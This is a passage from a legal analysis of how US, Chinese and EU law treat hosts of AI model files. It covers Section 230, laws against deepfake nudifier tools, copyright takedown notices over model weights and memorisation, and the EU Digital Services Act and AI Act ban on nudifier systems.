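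*Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) is closer to the dual-use problem. Mexico alleged that American gunmakers kept supplying dealers who sold to traffickers and designed rifles to appeal to drug cartels. The Court found that this did not amount to aiding and abetting, because the manufacturers had at most been indifferent to the illegal sales and the rifles were also popular with lawful buyers.

By this reasoning, a host that treats every upload alike faces little risk of liability just for knowing that some users make abusive images. The risk grows if a victim shows that a particular user is attacking her with a particular file, and grows further if the file has no lawful use. However, both decisions interpret federal law. State courts decide for themselves what counts as negligence or assistance, and legislatures can set a lower threshold for liability.

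### Laws aimed at tools and suppliers

California already let people sue those who made and disclosed sexual deepfakes of them. In October 2025, it extended that liability with the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 621* (2025). According to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, the bill adds anyone who "knowingly facilitates or recklessly aids or abets" that conduct. Recklessness is easier to prove than the culpable participation that *Taamneh* requires. The operator of a "deepfake pornography service" is presumed to know that the person depicted did not consent, unless it can produce that person's written consent.

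The law also reaches companies that keep such a service running. A supplier that receives evidence about the service and does not take all necessary steps to cut it off within 30 days is presumed to have broken the law. This resembles notice and takedown, except that the notice concerns a business rather than an item. LegiList's *AB 621* gives the maximum statutory damages as $50,000, or $250,000 if the violation was malicious. A firm that provides servers to a nudifier website is an obvious target. It is less clear that Millrace enables the "ongoing operation" of anything when someone downloads File D once and runs it elsewhere.

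Minnesota went further in 2026 with *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606*, in force since 1 August. It forbids anyone who owns or controls a website, application, program or other service to let users "access, download, or use" it to nudify a picture of an identifiable person. The ban applies to any tool that can do this, whatever its maker intended, so on its face it covers general image editors. Victims can recover up to three times their actual losses, and the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. The theoretical maximum for a file downloaded 200 times is therefore $100 million.

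The law exempts tools that require a user's "technical skill", which it defines as substantial individual skill and judgement in shaping the output. Conventional photo-editing software presumably qualifies. A host might argue that loading an adapter into an image model also takes skill, but that skill goes into installing the software, after which the user may only need to type a sentence. The Minnesota House Research Department's summary (2026) describes the exemption a little more broadly, as including "substantial application of the technology".

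The final subdivision of Minnesota's law leaves Section 230 unchanged, which could matter more to Millrace than the rest of the law. If Millrace had to examine every upload to comply, *Calise* would point towards immunity, although Minnesota is outside the Ninth Circuit and its courts need not follow that test. Goldman reports two 2025 rulings on short-term rentals that show how much a law's wording matters. One judge upheld a New Orleans rule that penalised Airbnb for collecting fees on unlicensed bookings. Another accepted Airbnb's challenge to a rule in Clark County, Nevada, that made platforms check and deactivate listings. Minnesota's ban on allowing downloads looks more like the Nevada rule, at least when the file belongs to someone else.

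The first challenge to the Minnesota law came from xAI, which runs its own image generator, so the case may not settle the position of hosts. xAI relied on the First Amendment, and whether that protects weights is a separate dispute. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* reports that on 4 September the judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue. The judge did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win, and xAI appealed the same day.

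The NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that reached the Senate calendar in 2026, would give people a right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness. The text published by the U.S. Congress also covers certain products and services that need the person's authorisation, which PYMNTS describes as services "primarily designed" to create unauthorised replicas. According to PolicyRisk's *NO FAKES Act of 2025*, the 2025 version would make a supplier liable if the tool is mainly designed for such replicas, has little other use, or is marketed for that purpose. Sellers of general-purpose tools would generally not be liable. Because the bill would create a federal intellectual property right, Section 230 would not bar claims under it.

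*Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act*, a summary from Sen. Blackburn's office, says that the bill would make platforms liable for hosting a replica they know to be unauthorised and would add a counter-notice procedure for users. A model is not itself a replica, so a complaint about File B would have to rely on the rule for tools. A court would then have to decide whether a host distributes the files it stores.

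### Images but not generators

The Take It Down Act of 2025 is the main federal law on non-consensual intimate imagery, but it does not cover models. The Act makes it a crime to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic fake. Since 19 May 2026 it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Both rules apply only to visual depictions of a person, and a weights file is not one, even if it can be used to generate many of them quickly.

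The Act would still apply to part of a model's page. If the uploader of File D illustrated it with a fake nude of a real woman, she could have the picture removed, but the file would stay available. The Act also does not cover creating the image. Hurley, a witness whose account the Minnesota House published, complained about this. She had given nudified images of herself to the local police and the FBI, and she told lawmakers that existing law offered "no path to justice".

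### Proposals to change Section 230

In December 2025 Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after the bill becomes law, giving Congress time to agree on a replacement. A 2023 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have removed the immunity for claims involving a service's "use or provision" of generative AI. A host that offers models for download arguably provides generative AI, so this wording could have covered Hugging Face as well as the companies that run chatbots.

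A marked-up version of the statute from Sen. Warner's office would replace "information" with "speech" and withdraw protection where the service accepted payment to make the speech available. A host could then not rely on the ordinary meaning of "information" and would have to show that weights are speech.

Congress has passed none of these proposals. In November 2026, senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*). Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that the courts have weakened the section more than Congress has. The evidence is mixed for stored software. *EZ Lynk* narrowed the protection, but Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* reports that a California judge used Section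 230 to dismiss a suit over fraudulent cryptocurrency apps on Google Play, while allowing an amended complaint.

### Files A, B and D

Suppose a man downloads File A, the general image editor, and uses it to undress a colleague in a photograph. If she sues Millrace for negligence, Millrace has a strong Section 230 defence, because the uploader supplied the file and she is in effect suing Millrace for publishing it. Even without the immunity, she would struggle to show that Millrace took part in the man's wrong, since the file has ordinary uses and Millrace didn't know him. The Minnesota law is her best argument, because it applies regardless of what the editor was made for, but Millrace would reply that the law preserves Section 230. If Millrace had run the editor on its own computers, she could argue that Millrace helped to create the picture.

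The woman whose face **File B** reproduces can sue the uploader if she can identify them. Section 230 would probably defeat claims against Millrace for invasion of privacy or negligence. A right of publicity claim has a better chance in the Third Circuit than in California, though she would have to show that her likeness has the commercial value or use that the state's law requires. The NO FAKES bill would improve her position considerably, because File B has little purpose other than making images of her without her permission.

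**File D** carries the most legal risk of the three. Its maker has no immunity, and the file has no apparent lawful use that would help Millrace under *Smith & Wesson*. But Section 230 immunity does not depend on how harmful the file is. If the uploader built it without Millrace's help, Millrace is probably immune from a victim's civil suit, even after she has complained. Millrace would be at much greater risk if it had recruited the maker, as EZ Lynk allegedly did, or taken a cut of sales.

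## Can a copyright notice take down a model?

In the United States, a copyright notice will usually get a model taken down. Few hosts have reason to argue, because complying keeps their safe harbour and refusing may mean defending themselves in court. Whether the sender has any right over the model is a separate question that depends on what the sender alleges. The sender may claim that it owns the weights, or that they contain copies of its work, help users copy it, or break copy protection.

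### From notice to restoration

Section 512(c), in the copyright title of the U.S. Code, protects a service that stores material for its users. It covers claims for money, so a court can still order the host to remove a file. Even before a notice arrives, the host must act if it learns of an infringement or of facts that make one apparent. It must also not earn money directly from infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control. The rest of the procedure runs as follows:

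1. The copyright owner or its agent sends the host's registered agent a signed notice. It must identify the work and the file, say where the file is, and give contact details. The sender states a good-faith belief that nobody authorised the use.
2. The host promptly removes the file and tells the uploader.
3. The uploader may send a counter-notice stating, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the host removed the file through mistake or misidentification. It must include a name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.
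4. The host forwards the counter-notice to the sender. It restores the file 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the sender reports that it has sued the uploader.
5. The host closes the accounts of repeat infringers "in appropriate circumstances".

The uploader carries more of the risk. The sender of a notice swears only that it is authorised to act for the owner, not that the file infringes, and it is liable for damages over a false claim only if it knew the claim was false. A hobbyist who contests a studio's notice has to give the studio's lawyers a home address, though the studio may be able to get it anyway, since Section 512 lets an owner obtain a subpoena for an uploader's identity. The host is protected from a suit by the uploader if it follows the takedown procedure in good faith.

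If a studio complains only that "some of your models" draw its character, Millrace has not received a valid notice and does not gain knowledge from the complaint. If a notice identifies the work and the file but lacks a signature, Millrace has to contact the sender before disregarding the notice.

Section 512 covers material that is "the subject of infringing activity" as well as material that infringes. A studio could argue that an adapter is the subject of infringing activity when people use it to draw a protected character. But the knowledge condition refers to activity using the material "on the system or network", which fits running the adapter on the host's servers much better than running it on a home computer. No court appears to have applied either phrase to a model.

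### The weights as the sender's own work

Meta sent the best-known copyright notices over model weights in March 2023, to Hugging Face and GitHub. It had released LLaMA, a family of language models, only to researchers who applied for access, but someone posted the weights publicly within about a week. GitHub removed llama-dl, a program by the developer Shawn Presser that downloaded the leaked weights from other people's computers. Presser argued in public that nobody can hold copyright in weights because software produces them. No court ruled on the dispute, and that summer Meta released the next version for general download.

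US copyright requires a human author who made some creative choices. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) the Supreme Court held that effort alone earns no protection, so the money a developer spends on training does not count. Compiled software qualifies because it translates code that a person wrote, but weights are not a translation of anything a person wrote. The best argument for protection is that developers choose the training data, the structure of the model and often thousands of example answers, much as a photographer chooses the scene and leaves the rest to the camera. However, no developer could predict the weights in the way a photographer can roughly predict the picture.

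In *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company* (2025), the Shanghai Jinshan District People's Court held that an adapter for drawing a character called Medusa was not a protected work, because its maker had contributed too little creative input. A hobbyist who feeds pictures into a standard training program has a weak claim to authorship, so the ruling gives little guidance on how a court would treat a company in Meta's position. Other countries might protect weights in other ways. British law has long given copyright to some computer-generated works without a human author, and the EU has a separate right that protects investment in databases, but it is not established that either applies to weights.

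Model licences also depend on whether weights have copyright. A copyright licence can bind everyone who copies a file. If weights have no copyright, the licence is at most a contract between the developer and the people who accepted it, and the developer has no basis for a notice against a stranger who uploads the file again. Section 512 does not require a host to check that the sender's work qualifies for copyright, so Millrace can remove the file without resolving this question and leave the uploader to object.

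### Copies inside the weights

A more ambitious notice would allege that a model contains somebody else's songs, books or pictures. In *The Files Are in the Computer*, the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann offer a definition of memorisation that a court could use. A model has memorised a piece of training data if someone can reconstruct from it a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. They argue that the model is then itself a copy under US law, even though nobody can point to the weights that hold the work. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object that fixes a work so that people can perceive it, directly or with the aid of a machine.

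Cooper and Grimmelmann reject developers' common reply that a model holds only statistical patterns, arguing that a pattern can be detailed enough to be the work. Even if they are right, a model that has memorised one novel is not a copy of everything else in its training data, and fair use, the US defence for certain unauthorised uses, may still excuse the copying. *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models* (2025), by Cooper and colleagues, reports that Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released for download, had memorised a few famous books almost entirely, but that even the largest models had not memorised most of the books tested.

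In the leading British case, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over the image model Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, as Tobitt (2025) reported in *Press Gazette*. It still claimed that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" into the country. The High Court rejected that claim in November 2025 because, on the evidence, the weights had never contained or stored copies of Getty's photographs, according to Adde (2026) in *Getty Images v Stability AI*.

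However, the judge noted that offering the weights for download, and the downloads that followed, amounted to importation, as the law firm Paul Weiss explains. If a model were an infringing copy, distributing it in the course of business could therefore be unlawful for anyone who knew or had reason to believe that it was one. A notice might give Millrace that knowledge. In December 2025, Getty obtained permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy". It argues that an article can be an infringing copy without having held an actual copy. The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

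A week after the High Court's ruling, a Munich court found copies of song lyrics inside a model. GEMA, the German society that licenses music for songwriters, had sued OpenAI over nine lyrics that ChatGPT could reproduce. According to the headnotes of the judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025), a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original with the output from a simple prompt. The headnotes also treat a memorised text as a reproduction, because the weights fix it physically and people can perceive it indirectly.

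OpenAI appealed in early December, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still pending when Simmons & Simmons published *GEMA v Suno AI* in August 2026. German scholars disagree about the ruling. In lecture slides, Förster (2026) lists Hofmann as broadly persuaded and Peukert as opposed. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the court also mentioned C-250/25, a Hungarian case before the EU's Court of Justice that could clarify the interpretation of the law.

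The same Munich court went further in July 2026 in a case against the song generator Suno. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics of hits such as "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool", with a title and a style but no melody, and Suno produced recognisable versions of the tunes. The Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Suno to stop storing the works as model parameters in Germany and to stop offering the model there without GEMA's consent. The storage order applied to an American company because the model was held on servers in Germany to give German users quick responses. GEMA can enforce both orders provisionally if it posts security of €150,000 for each.

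The London and Munich rulings conflict less than they appear to. The Munich judges had evidence of matching lyrics and melodies, while the High Court proceeded on evidence that Stable Diffusion held no copies. The High Court also applied a rule on importing articles, and the Munich court applied one on reproduction. A host cannot assume from Getty that an image model contains no copies, especially if the model is a small adapter trained on a few dozen pictures.

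Proving memorisation can take many attempts. For "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German pop hit, GEMA's side entered the same prompt 176 times, and for "Big in Japan" 124 times. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the court still attributed the outputs to Suno rather than its users, because the prompts were simple and Suno had trained the model. That reasoning does not carry over directly to Millrace, which has not trained any models. But a host with servers in Germany would be storing any copy the weights contain, and would need the EU's hosting exemption to protect it.

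### Helping users to infringe

If the weights contain no copy of a work, its owner can still complain that people use the model to make infringing pictures. The users are then the primary infringers, and anyone else can only be secondarily liable. US copyright law recognises two kinds of secondary liability. Vicarious liability falls on someone who profits directly from an infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Contributory liability falls on someone who intends the infringement, and the Supreme Court narrowed it sharply in March 2026.

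The Court built on two earlier decisions. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax video recorder and lost because the machine was capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), two companies distributed file-sharing software that also had lawful uses, but they promoted it as a tool for infringement. The Court held that a jury could find them liable for encouraging their users to infringe.

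The third case concerned Cox, an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for music companies sent Cox 163,148 notices about connections used to share music illegally. Cox cut off 32 subscribers for infringement in that period, and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion. In *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the finding of contributory liability. A provider has the intent required for this liability only if it induces infringement or offers a service tailored to infringement, meaning one without substantial lawful uses. Knowing about infringement and failing to prevent it is not enough.

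Justice Sotomayor agreed with the outcome but not the majority's rule, and would have left open liability for ordinary aiding and abetting. She warned that the majority had made the safe harbour obsolete for internet providers because they no longer need a defence. The majority replied that Section 512 creates defences and does not itself impose liability.

A model host has more control over infringing material than Cox had. Millrace stores the file and can remove it in seconds, whereas Cox could not see what its subscribers did or delete what they shared. The Ninth Circuit had earlier held, in *Perfect 10 v. Amazon* (2007), that a computer system operator may be liable if it knows of specific infringing material on its system and fails to take simple measures against it. That rule is hard to reconcile with *Cox*, which refers to service providers in general.

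It is also unclear what counts as the "service". Millrace as a whole has many lawful uses, but an adapter that draws one character has far fewer. The Court took its two categories from patent law, where a supplier is liable for a part that it knows to be "especially made or especially adapted" for infringement. Under this design-purpose test, the uploader of File C would be much more likely to be liable than the host.

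Hosts still have good reasons to honour notices. *Cox* did not change the law on vicarious liability, and a host that charges for particular downloads or takes a fee for each generated picture may be profiting directly from infringement. The ruling also does not help a host if a copyright owner sues it as a primary infringer for distributing weights that contain copies. In *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, the law firm Perkins Coie expects most providers to keep following the safe harbour's rules for additional protection.

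### Two adapters in Chinese courts

Chinese courts have ruled directly on adapters, and they put more weight on what the host should have noticed. The first of the two cases concerned Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. According to the law firm CMS, Shanghai Xinchuanghua sued Hangzhou Shuimu, which ran a site where users could train models and generate pictures. Users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, trained an adapter on them and published it, and others used it to draw the character.

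In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court found that the platform had not itself infringed copyright, and accepted that it had no general duty to check uploads in advance. The court still held the platform liable for aiding its users' infringement, because it should have known what they were doing.

China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* sets out the court's factors. The platform earned membership fees and rewarded users who published models, so the court expected more care from it than from the supplier of an open-source base model. Ultraman is famous, and the adapter's cover or sample picture showed the character. The court also relied on the fact that an adapter makes the model draw the same character reliably and that other users can apply it repeatedly. Without an adapter, generated pictures are normally unpredictable, so a platform can more easily argue that it could not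 foresee an infringement.

The platform argued that it had a notice-and-takedown system. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the court found no clear evidence of a prominent complaint channel. The user agreement also said that the platform would not review uploads. After the claimant sued, the platform blocked some of the content and began checking uploads for intellectual property, which the court took as proof that it could have done so earlier. The court ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and adapters and to pay 30,000 yuan (about $4,200), a tenth of what the claimant had asked for. A higher court in Hangzhou upheld the result in December 2024. It rejected a separate claim of unfair competition, partly because it saw the platform's late measures as a sign of a constructive attitude.

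The Medusa case, mentioned earlier for its ruling on authorship, had the opposite outcome for the platform. A user had trained an adapter on images of Medusa, a character from the fantasy series *Fights Break Sphere*, and published it for commercial purposes. In November 2025 the Shanghai court held the user liable for copying the character and spreading it online. It cleared the platform, which had warned users about infringement, set up complaint and review procedures, removed the infringing models promptly, updated its screening and forwarded the claimant's notices to the user.

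The clearest difference between the platforms is how they dealt with complaints. The Medusa platform had a working system and acted on the notices, whereas the Ultraman platform acted only after a lawsuit. Promotion probably mattered as well. The Ultraman adapters appeared among the home page recommendations and under a heading called "IP Works", so the platform could hardly claim to have overlooked them. Published summaries of Medusa mention no such promotion, but they are short, and the judgment was not public when Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, compared the cases. The type of file does not explain the different outcomes, since both cases involved adapters made to draw someone else's character.

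Li and colleagues also describe an earlier Ultraman case, in which the Guangzhou Internet Court held a platform directly liable because its own system had generated the pictures. The court awarded 10,000 yuan in damages. Together, the rulings give Chinese hosts a fairly clear set of precautions, and the penalties so far have been small.

### Tools that break copy protection

Section 1201 of US copyright law forbids circumventing technical measures that protect a work and separately forbids supplying tools for doing so. The ban on tools applies if the maker designed the tool primarily for circumvention, if it has only limited commercial use otherwise, or if the supplier markets it for circumvention. A supplier can break the law even if no one copies anything. Judges applied the ban to DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs, in 2000.

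A claim that a host supplies a forbidden tool does not fit neatly into notice and takedown, because section 512 covers copyright infringement and supplying such a tool is a separate wrong. The host may therefore have no safe harbour for the tool and no statutory counter-notice to offer its uploader. The Recording Industry Association of America nonetheless framed its 2020 demand over youtube-dl as a takedown notice.

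The association relied on YouTube's "rolling cipher", a frequently changing calculation that hides the address of each audio or video file. It also pointed out that tests in the code used well-known songs. The Electronic Frontier Foundation replied for the developers that YouTube sends every browser the instructions for working out the address, and that youtube-dl follows them as a browser does, without needing a password or secret key. The developers also removed the songs from the tests.

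After restoring the program, GitHub set up a review procedure for claims under Section 1201. Engineers and lawyers examine each credible claim before GitHub removes anything, and the developer gets a chance to respond or change the code. GitHub leaves the code online if the claim is unclear. A model host could copy this procedure, though it would need staff who can test models as well as read code.

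German courts have been less sympathetic to youtube-dl. In 2023 the Hamburg Regional Court treated the cipher as an effective protection measure and held the company that hosted the project's website liable. The company appealed. The Munich court that ruled against Suno also described the cipher as a technical protection measure, and said Suno had circumvented it to collect recordings for training.

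Section 1201 will rarely justify removing a model. A model trained to defeat the encryption on e-books would be an obvious target, but image and language models generally have nothing to do with protection measures. Even if a developer breaks the law by copying protected recordings for training, the finished model is not a tool for breaking protection.

### Article 17 and open-source platforms

EU law imposes heavier copyright duties on some hosts. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive applies to services with a main purpose of giving the public access to large amounts of protected works uploaded by users, if they organise and promote those works for profit. YouTube is the standard example. Such a service counts as communicating the works to the public itself, and it cannot rely on the hosting exemption for them. It must make best efforts to obtain licences, keep out works that owners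 have identified, and stop removed works from returning. On a model host, that could mean screening new adapters against a list of copyrighted characters.

The Directive excludes platforms for developing and sharing open-source software. Hugging Face might qualify, since its layout resembles GitHub's and the exclusion is not limited to non-profit organisations. But weights may not be software, and many popular models have licences that restrict their use, so they are not open source in the usual sense.

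Hugging Face may not need the exclusion. If weights are not protected works and contain none, hosting them does not count as storing large amounts of protected works. The Munich rulings weaken this argument because they treat a model that has memorised a song as a copy of the song. Civitai is more exposed because it also runs a large picture gallery where users post images of other people's characters. No court appears to have decided how Article 17 applies to either kind of site.

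The Court of Justice's ruling in *YouTube and Cyando* (2021) applies to hosts outside Article 17. A platform does not communicate its users' uploads to the public merely by providing the site, but it may do so if it knows of a specific infringing file and does not remove it promptly. Copyright owners can give it that knowledge by sending a notice under the Digital Services Act.

### A notice against File C

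The studio that owns the cartoon character sends Millrace a notice with the address of File C's page, which also shows sample drawings of the character. The drawings are the easiest part of the complaint, because they are ordinary infringing pictures unless fair use excuses them. Millrace could remove them and leave the adapter online, but the studio has asked it to remove both.

The claim about the adapter itself is harder. US law protects distinctive characters as well as individual drawings of them, so a new picture of the character can infringe even if it matches nothing in the training data. But File C holds only changes to a larger model and cannot produce a picture without it.

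*Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998) gives the studio some support. Players of Duke Nukem 3D had made extra levels in files that contained no artwork but specified which of the game's own pictures to display. The Ninth Circuit held that the files infringed the game's copyright because they described the resulting scenes in exact detail. File C makes a character recognisable but does not fix any particular scene, so the uploader could fairly argue that the case is different. A Munich court might not consider that difference important if simple prompts reliably produced the character.

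Millrace probably removes the file anyway. If it refused and lost the safe harbour, the studio would find contributory liability hard to prove after *Cox*, unless Millrace had promoted File C as a way to copy the character. But the studio could still allege direct infringement or vicarious liability, and Millrace has little reason to defend a file that may earn it nothing.

If the uploader sends a counter-notice that reaches Millrace on Monday 3 August 2026, Millrace forwards it to the studio and restores the file between 17 and 21 August, unless it first hears that the studio has sued. Many hobbyists would not risk a lawsuit over an adapter they made in an evening, so the removal would usually stand without a judge reviewing File C. The studio would need a separate notice for each host that had mirrored the file, and would have more trouble finding models that other users had already merged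 it into.

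## Is a model "illegal content" under the EU's Digital Services Act?

A model is illegal content under the Digital Services Act (DSA) if another EU law or a member state's law makes the file, or supplying it, unlawful. Few of these laws dealt with AI tools until recently. On 2 December 2026, an EU ban took effect on "nudifiers", AI systems that make fake nudes of real people. The ban probably does not bind a host that only stores files, but anyone who complains to a host about a nudifier can now cite it, and a host that ignores a well-founded complaint may lose its exemption from liability.

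### In itself, or in relation to an activity

Article 3(h) defines illegal content as information that breaks any kind of EU or member state law "in itself or in relation to an activity", such as selling a product or providing a service. An advertisement for counterfeit handbags is illegal content even if every word is true, because selling the bags is unlawful.

Recital 12, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's rules, refers to information "irrespective of its form", which suggests that weights can count as information. Arguing otherwise would not help a host, because the exemption from liability also covers only stored information.

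The first half of the definition covers files that are unlawful whatever anyone does with them. A file can be unlawful because of what it contains. In the case against OpenAI, the Munich court treated memorised song lyrics as a reproduction inside the model. If higher courts agree, a copy of such a model on a public server in the EU could be illegal content in the same way as a pirated album, unless a copyright exception applies. A file can also be unlawful because of its purpose. EU copyright law requires member states to ban the distribution of programs designed to break copy protection, so such a program is illegal content even if it contains nobody else's work. No EU law bans a class of model weights because of their purpose in this way.

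The second half is broader, and its limits are less clear. Almost any model has some connection to unlawful activity, since somebody could use it for fraud or defamation. Recital 12 suggests that a loose connection is not enough. It gives the example of an eyewitness video of a crime, which is not illegal content merely because it shows an illegal act, provided that recording and sharing it are lawful. On this reading, a model falls under the second half only if some rule makes publishing or supplying it unlawful. File A, the general image editor, is connected to abuse in roughly the way a camera is. But if a law forbids supplying nudifiers, a page that offers one for download is comparable to the handbag advertisement.

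Before December 2026, a complainant would usually have had to rely on the criminal law of complicity. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes, and aiding it, by June 2027. *How the EU plans to ban non-consensual ‘nudifier apps’*, by Heinz and Batista Cabanas, points out that the directive does not specifically target such apps. The fake picture is therefore clearly illegal content once someone posts it, but a complaint against the generator would depend on what its supplier knew and intended.

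National laws also differ, so a file may be illegal content in one member state and lawful in another. A host can block the page only for visitors from the state where it is illegal.

### When a host knows that a model is illegal

Under Article 6, a host is not liable for what its users store if it has no "actual knowledge of illegal activity or illegal content". Once it has that knowledge, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the item or disable access. In claims for damages, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent is enough. A host can also lose the exemption by taking control of the material. In June 2026 the EU's Court of Justice treated knowledge and control as separate grounds for losing it, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance*.

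The Act sets no deadline in hours for removing illegal content. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a weakness and contrasts it with the 48 hours that American and British rules allow for intimate images. The researchers searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, whom the sites depicted in such material or associated with it. Only eight appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 had pages that linked to an AI tool beside their biography or portrait. Such a page identifies a person and links to a tool for making images of them, but a rule about removing images cannot apply until a visitor makes one.

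Article 16 requires every host, whatever its size, to let people report illegal content electronically. A full notice has four parts:

- an explanation of why the item is illegal;
- its exact location, usually a web address;
- the sender's name and email address, except in reports of child sexual abuse;
- a statement that the sender believes the notice to be accurate and complete.

A notice gives the host knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination". Under Recital 22, a host does not acquire knowledge just by being generally aware that people store illegal material on its service. Hugging Face therefore learns little about the other models on its site from the finding that seven of nine image-editing models there would undress a person. A notice has to identify a particular page and explain which law the file breaks.

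The uploader's own words are often the best evidence. If File D's page offers to "undress anyone", a moderator can understand it without an expert. Other pages contain less information, so the sender of a notice may have to describe what is stored around the file. Transformer found a video model of an actress whose file name did not reveal a pornographic purpose, but the uploader had stored it among many models clearly intended for pornography. A notice with only the file's address would have left out the other models, which were the most useful evidence.

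If a model's page has no description, somebody must test the file. Gorwa and Veale's doubts about notices that rely on scientific analysis are probably justified where the evidence needs interpretation, such as a statistical finding that a model has memorised a book. But Article 16(3) refers only to a *legal* examination. The sender of a notice could supply the prompt, the settings and the resulting picture, and the host could repeat the test in a few minutes without consulting a lawyer. The sender would be wise to test with a photograph of herself or an image of a computer-generated person, because making a fake nude of somebody else could be an offence.

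Article 8 prohibits any general obligation on hosts to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegality, so a regulator cannot order Millrace to test every upload for the ability to undress people. But in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook* (2019), the Court of Justice allowed national courts to order the removal of posts identical to one they had found defamatory, and of equivalent posts if the host did not have to make an independent assessment of them. A court could probably order Millrace to block exact copies of File D by their digital fingerprint. If someone had merged File D into a full model, Millrace could recognise it only by testing, which looks much more like an independent assessment. Millrace may still choose to test uploads, and under Article 7 it would not lose its exemption by investigating voluntarily and in good faith.

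### Reasons, small hosts and very large ones

Article 17 requires a host that acts against a file to give the uploader a statement of reasons. The statement must set out the facts, the law or term of service on which the host relied, any use of automated tools and the ways to object. The duty covers demotion and other restrictions on visibility as well as removal, so a host must also explain a decision to hide a model from its listings for breaking its rules. The uploader can complain to the platform, take the dispute to an approved out-of-court body, or sue. Unlike an American counter-notice, an objection does not oblige the host to restore the file by a certain day.

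Platforms with fewer than 50 staff and a yearly turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million do not have to run the complaint system or take part in the out-of-court procedure. Articles 16 and 17 still apply to them, so an archive site run by two people needs a reporting channel if it serves users in the EU. Hugging Face is too large to qualify for the exemption.

The heaviest duties fall on services that at least 10% of the EU population visit each month, which the European Commission designates and supervises (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Each year they must assess how their design and use contribute to wider harms, including gender-based violence, reduce those risks, and pay for an independent audit. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list as a search engine, and Reddit and Roblox as platforms. It does not appear to have designated any model host. Hugging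 Face has 18 million users worldwide, far below the threshold of 45 million in the EU, although the Act also counts visitors without accounts. National authorities supervise all other services, which have fewer obligations. The DSA's closest equivalent to a duty of care therefore does not apply to the services that store most public models.

### The ban on nudifier systems

Product law offers a second route. The AI Act of 2024 treats AI systems much like machines or toys. It imposes duties on whoever puts them on the market and bans a short list of practices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two items to that list, in Article 5. One concerns child sexual abuse material. The other, point (ba), forbids "the placing on the market, the putting into service or the use" of AI systems that produce or alter "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" showing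 an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent.

Read alone, point (ba) could cover most image generators. A new paragraph 1a narrows it by limiting the ban on supply to two cases:

1. Making such material is the system's intended purpose.
2. Such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works, a user can get it without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

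The first case depends on the purpose for which a tool was designed. The second covers general tools but lets their makers comply by adding safeguards, whereas Minnesota's law depends mainly on what a tool can do. The ban on use is narrower and applies only to someone who uses a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. Point (ba) does not cover cartoons or pictures of invented people.

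The recitals list acceptable safeguards, including cleaned training data, training the model to refuse, filters on prompts and outputs, and detection of abuse. Whether these are adequate depends on the state of the art and on foreseeable attempts to get round them. Fewer of them suit a downloadable file. Cleaned data and refusal training affect the weights themselves, so their effects remain in the file, but users can easily delete a filter in the surrounding software. The recitals partly allow for this by requiring only corrections that are reasonable for the way a system is released, with open-source releases as an example.

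AlgorithmWatch (2026), a Berlin campaign group, strongly supported the ban, arguing that the DSA mainly addresses how such images spread. Köver (2026) reports in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the group also warned against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. According to Köver, the new rules respond to this concern by making a person who strips the safeguards from an open model responsible for the altered system.

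### Whether a host places a model on the market

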